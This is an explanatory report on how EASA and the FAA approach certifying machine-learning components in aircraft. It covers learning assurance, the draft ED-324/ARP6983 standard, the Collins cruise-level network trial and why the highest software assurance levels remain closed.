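In a paper for an Asia-Pacific aviation conference, EASA (2026) classifies AI systems by how much people do. AI Level 1 systems assist people, AI Level 2 systems decide or act automatically under human oversight, and AI Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention. These levels are separate from software levels A to E. A runway detector that advises pilots in clear daylight would probably be AI Level 1 and software Level C. If it landed the aircraft while a pilot supervised, it could be AI Level 2 and software Level A.

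*Learning assurance* is EASA's counterpart to development assurance. It consists of planned, systematic work to show with adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and handle new inputs and disturbances well enough.

The stated level of performance is necessary because a network can be wrong even if nobody made a mistake. Developers can correct errors in the learning process, such as a mislabelled image or a test image that slips into the training set. But a team that avoids all such errors will normally still end up with a network that misses some runways, so the requirements have to specify how many it may miss.

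The W-shaped process that EASA and Daedalean proposed in 2020 fits this work into a conventional project. The first V ends with a trained and tested network. In the second V, that network in effect becomes the specification for a program that runs on the aircraft's computer. Engineers write the program, check that the network still performs as it did after training, and then test the whole system.

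Bezzecchi and colleagues pick out these objectives from EASA's guidance. The examples in the last column are for a runway detector.

| Objectives | What developers must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| DM-07, DM-08 | Define quality requirements for the data and verify that the data meet them | Check that the images include every permitted approach angle and that the corners are labelled correctly |
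| LM-02, LM-05 | Choose performance measures and evaluate the network on independent data that reflect operation | Measure the sideways error on approaches to unfamiliar airports |
| LM-03 | Identify the training hardware and software, and qualify them if the approval relies on them | Record which version of the training program produced the weights |
| LM-04 | Give quantifiable bounds on generalisation | State how large the average error could be on new approaches |
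| LM-06 | Document every change between the trained network and the installed one, and show that none makes it worse | Repeat the tests after converting the weights to a smaller number format |

LM-04 is difficult to meet for large networks because bounds calculated from training are often vacuous. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to combine extensive tests on varied data with theoretical analysis.

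LM-06 matters because small changes to the weights can add up. Suppose the training computer stores weights to many decimal places, but the aircraft's computer stores them in steps of 1/127, or about 0.008. A weight of 0.003 then becomes zero. If a neuron multiplies a thousand inputs of 1 by 0.003 each and adds the results, its total is 3 before the conversion and 0 afterwards. Comparing the weights before and after conversion would show that nearly all of them had changed a little, but only testing the converted network can show whether the changes affect its answers. If the manufacturer later switches to another processor, it must analyse which objectives it has to meet again.

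EASA also expects *explainability*, which means understandable and relevant information about how the network produces its results. Engineers need this information to investigate anomalies, and pilots need it to judge whether to rely on an answer. For a camera system, it might include a heatmap of the parts of the image that most influenced the output. If the developers cannot fully explain the network's internal logic, EASA expects additional safety measures. It also wants the system to record data for in-service monitoring and accident investigations.

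A learned component cannot get a lower assurance level just because it is part of a larger system. Read strictly, this rule conflicts with the argument for the Runway Sign Classifier, whose designers wanted to meet Level C with two Level D networks and a monitor. A manufacturer could still add a monitor to make the aircraft safer, but should not count on it to reduce the work required on the network.

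### The proposed European rules

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft for public comment and its first proposal to turn this guidance into rules. EASA wrote it in response to the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, and expects it to maintain the current level of safety. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for AI Levels 1 and 2. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025), it includes supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the right answer, and unsupervised learning, in which the examples come without answers.

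The comment period closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA had not published its responses by September.

The first proposal is generic, so it does not specify how the certification rules for aircraft manufacturers will change. A second proposal is supposed to set out the changes for each field of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) gave 2026 as the date for the second proposal, but it had not been published by September. The work is extensive because the regulations that EASA lists as affected include those on pilots, air traffic control and aerodromes.

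The guidance has moved ahead of the proposed rules. On 3 June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and took comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it adds reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic. It also explores AI Level 3, where the responsible person may be elsewhere or not present at all, while the proposed rules in NPA 2025-07 stop at AI Level 2.

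### The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983

EASA's objectives set out what developers must achieve, but developers also need a more detailed standard for how to achieve it. A joint EUROCAE and SAE committee has been working on one since 2019. Its draft, ED-324/ARP6983, could do for learned components what DO-178C does for software, if both regulators recognise it.

The draft's basic unit is the *machine-learning constituent*. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, defines it as one or more trained models together with the data processing they need to run. For a runway detector, this could include the network, the program that shrinks each camera image for it, and the program that chooses among the boxes the network outputs. The developers treat these parts as one unit because a network trained on sharp images may fail if the shrinking program blurs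 them.

Once the developers have trained and verified the constituent, engineers implement it under the existing standards, using DO-178C for software and DO-254 for hardware. Neither standard changes. DO-178C is well suited to the software step, which requires checking that a program carries out its specification.

A program that reproduces the trained network's mistakes passes that check, so someone must find those mistakes before the hand-over or in tests of the whole system.

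The hand-over also needs its own check. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers cannot check item by item whether the installed model matches the trained one. For example, the image program and the network might each stay within their own rounding limits, yet together move the box further than either team expected. Engineers therefore have to assess the match after combining the parts.

The first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service. Manufacturers cannot use it if the safety assessment assigns the constituent to Level A or B. It also leaves out human factors and information security, which the committee is studying separately. A later issue is meant to add techniques such as reinforcement learning.

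Publication of ED-324 has slipped. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December. The supporting information and worked examples were scheduled for mid-2027, so the first users may have to apply the standard without them.

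According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA worried that the standard would come too late to support its rulemaking. The FAA's objection was more basic and follows from how it wants to judge a trained network.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA released its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* on 24 July 2024, according to The Air Current. The roadmap keeps existing aviation requirements and methods except where they prove inadequate. The FAA already finds conventional methods inadequate in one respect, because they assume that a designer can explain every aspect of a design. This assumption does not readily extend to a system that learned its task.

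The FAA distinguishes *learned* AI, which stays fixed after training, from *learning* AI, which adapts in operation. Its first approvals will be for learned AI. It also wants engineers to treat AI as a computer or an algorithm and never as a person, because the people who design a system, not the system itself, are responsible for its mistakes.

Unlike EASA, the FAA leaves ethics out of its assurance method, though it treats bias as a safety problem when it makes a system less safe. Its example is a system that monitors pilots' health and works better for some ethnic groups than others. The designer would have to show that the system works for all pilots.

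For a new technology, the FAA and the applicant record the open questions and their agreed answers in an *issue paper*. This lets the FAA approve something that no standard covers. The phrase "in a manner acceptable to the Administrator" appears throughout the US rules, and Jon Damush, who runs the avionics company uAvionix, calls it a skeleton key for new technology.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has also described six engineering characteristics of a trained model. Applicants are supposed to write requirements for each one and show that the installed system meets them. The examples here are for a network that recommends a cruising altitude.

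| Characteristic | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output agrees with the expected output in the data | The recommendation is within 500 feet of the altitude in the data |
| Behaviour | What the model outputs, both inside and outside its operational design domain | Its answer for a normal flight, and its answer for an impossible weight |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error in use | The average error on new flights |
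| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | 95% confidence that the error is below 1,000 feet |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes slightly | The effect of 100 kilograms of extra fuel |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Flights at every weight from nearly empty to full |

The list gives no pass marks, so the applicant and the FAA have to agree on them, which can take some thought even for a simple function. If 100 kilograms of fuel changed the recommended altitude from 36,000 to 28,000 feet, something would probably be wrong with the network. But aircraft flying in the same direction often use altitudes 2,000 feet apart, so a tiny change in weight can correctly change the recommendation from 36,000 to 34,000 feet. A requirement that small changes in weight always have small effects would reject that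 correct answer.

### The Recommended Cruise Level network

Collins Aerospace took its Recommended Cruise Level function to the FAA as a trial. This Level D function suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot, who decides whether to follow the advice. A conventional algorithm can do the same job but needs a lot of computation, so Collins replaced it with a small neural network.

Collins chose this function to test the approval process. Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at the company, said that the function offered no new capability and that Collins worked with the FAA for more than a year, according to *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), a report from an American business aviation conference.

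Collins first sent the FAA a white paper with three kinds of evidence. The first part described the network's design, intended use and operational design domain. The second described the training data, how Collins had collected and selected them, and the training procedure, including the tools and settings. The third gave test results for accuracy, reliability and the function's other requirements. The FAA and Collins then agreed on a means of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved issue paper. It applies to several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum standards for types of equipment. Although the network was only one part of a larger program, the FAA did not relax its requirements for it.

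This is a precedent, but for an unusually easy case. A conventional algorithm already exists, so Collins can in principle calculate the right answer for any flight and compare it with the network's, millions of times if necessary. Developers of a runway detector have no such algorithm to check against. Because the software was Level D, Collins also did not have to replace the checks that suit networks worst, such as structural coverage.

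Ford says the project proved that certification "could be done", and Bezzecchi and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. An issue paper settles what evidence the FAA will accept, but Collins would still have to present that evidence for a specific piece of equipment and get it approved. No such approval seems to have been publicly announced by early December 2026.

No formal approval of a learned component seems to have been announced in Europe either, although Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that several manufacturers had applied to EASA and that the first approvals were expected by the end of that year. EASA's conference paper of September 2026 lists the agency's recent work on AI, including the concept papers, the proposed rules and MLEAP, but no approved product. This is only weak evidence that no approval exists, since the list is about guidance and research, and a small approval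 could pass without publicity.

### Two meanings of unintended behaviour

Regulators and developers do not always mean the same thing by "unintended behaviour". In DO-178C's sense, it is behaviour that no requirement specifies. Cofer uses the term this way when he asks how developers can show that training has not introduced any. In the FAA's list of characteristics, it is whatever the model outputs for inputs outside its operational design domain, and everything it outputs for inputs inside the domain counts as intended.

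The difference is easiest to see with a runway detector whose domain excludes snow. Suppose it is required only to draw a box around any runway in view and to report "no position" in snow.

| What the detector does | DO-178C's sense | FAA's sense |
|---|---|---|
| Draws a box around a motorway on a clear day | Unintended | Intended, but with a large error |
| Draws a box around a field in snow | Unintended | Unintended |
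| Reports "no position" in snow | Intended | Unintended, though harmless |

Developers who looked for unintended behaviour only in the FAA's sense would search outside the domain and rely on error statistics to reveal mistakes involving motorways. But if one image in 10,000 shows a motorway, and the detector wrongly draws a box around every motorway, its error rate rises by only 0.01 percentage points.

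DO-178C's definition depends on good requirements. If the requirements were for the detector to report a position for every image, a confident guess in snow would count as required behaviour, even though the developers never trained the network on snow. The FAA's definition would flag that guess. Neither definition helps much if an annotator labelled a motorway as a runway and the team treats its training images as requirements, because the box around the motorway is then required and lies inside the domain.

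The FAA's definition also depends on where the developers set the boundaries of the domain. *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* explains that developers commonly take the lowest and highest value of each input in the training data and allow every combination of values in between. For the cruise-level network, the air temperature might run from −60°C to 40°C and the altitude from sea level to 40,000 feet. The domain would then include air at 40°C and 40,000 feet, which no aircraft will ever meet. A proof tool could report that the network gives a dangerous answer there, and the developers would waste time on it.

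The talk proposes using the *convex hull* of the data instead, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains every data point. Hot air at high altitude would then fall outside the domain, and the network's answer there would change from intended to unintended even though the network itself stayed the same. But the hull can contain gaps where the developers have no data, and it can leave out a rare but real combination that they never recorded.

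### Judging the process or the finished network

The FAA objects that the draft standard focuses too much on how developers produce a model and too little on the model they install. Many in industry would also prefer regulators to look at the result. Ford says Collins verifies a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, "not by its implementation choice". He points out that a fixed network always gives the same output for the same input. Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation, an air-taxi developer, also describes machine learning as just one way to implement a function.

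A team can follow every step of a process and still produce a poor network. Reviewers also cannot read a network's weights as they would read code, so it makes sense to measure what the network does.

EASA replies that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process". A perfect test score, for example, is weaker evidence if the developers picked the best of twenty networks than if they trained only one. A regulator could not tell which from the finished network and its score alone, but the development records would show it, and also whether the developers trained on any test images.

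Durand says that developers must prove their training data represent the weather, light and geometry the aircraft will meet. Nobody can establish this by examining the finished weights.

The two sides are closer in practice than the dispute suggests. EASA's objectives include testing the trained network on independent data and checking the installed version. The FAA asked Collins about its data and training procedure as well as its test results. The committee behind the draft standard describes its approach as performance-based, with a process meant to limit development errors.

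The FAA and EASA use some terms differently, which could cause trouble in a joint project. In *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems*, Pham (2025), the FAA's chief adviser on machine learning, gives an engineering view in which the developers of the training software are responsible for learning assurance and the developers of the model are responsible for its behaviour. For EASA, learning assurance covers both, along with the data.

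A manufacturer that wants to sell in both markets may therefore have to prepare two sets of evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues fear that the cost could keep useful systems off aircraft. They want the agencies to run joint trial projects and accept each other's findings. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agencies agreed in June 2026 on regular leadership reviews of certification and flight-deck automation. These reviews could help, but they do not establish a common standard.

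### Why Levels A and B remain closed

EASA will initially accept only components below Level B that learned from labelled examples before installation. It says this is because machine learning forces a change of method. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote the manager of its AI programme, who calls the technology disruptive because developers have to move from assuring requirements, software and hardware to assuring the learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that operational experience is limited and accepted assurance techniques are lacking. EASA intends to revisit the limit as techniques improve.

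The standards committee similarly says that it capped its guidance at Level C to guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. The committee works by consensus, and its members, who include regulators, have not agreed on even initial guidance for the higher levels.

The FAA wants to introduce learned components in stages and describes no fixed limit on their use. It would start where a failure does little harm, learn from those uses, and adapt its methods before allowing riskier ones. Experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights could provide early experience. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year research project, still finds uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

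These reasons concern what regulators can currently check, not whether a network could ever be safe enough for Level A. Experience at lower levels will help with some of this, for example by showing whether data reviews catch the errors that matter, but it will do much less to demonstrate the required failure rates. If 1,000 aircraft each used the cruise-level network for 3,000 hours a year without a failure, the first year would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below about one per million hours. That limit is 1,000 times the Level A target, and it would apply to a network that recommends altitudes, not to one that finds runways.
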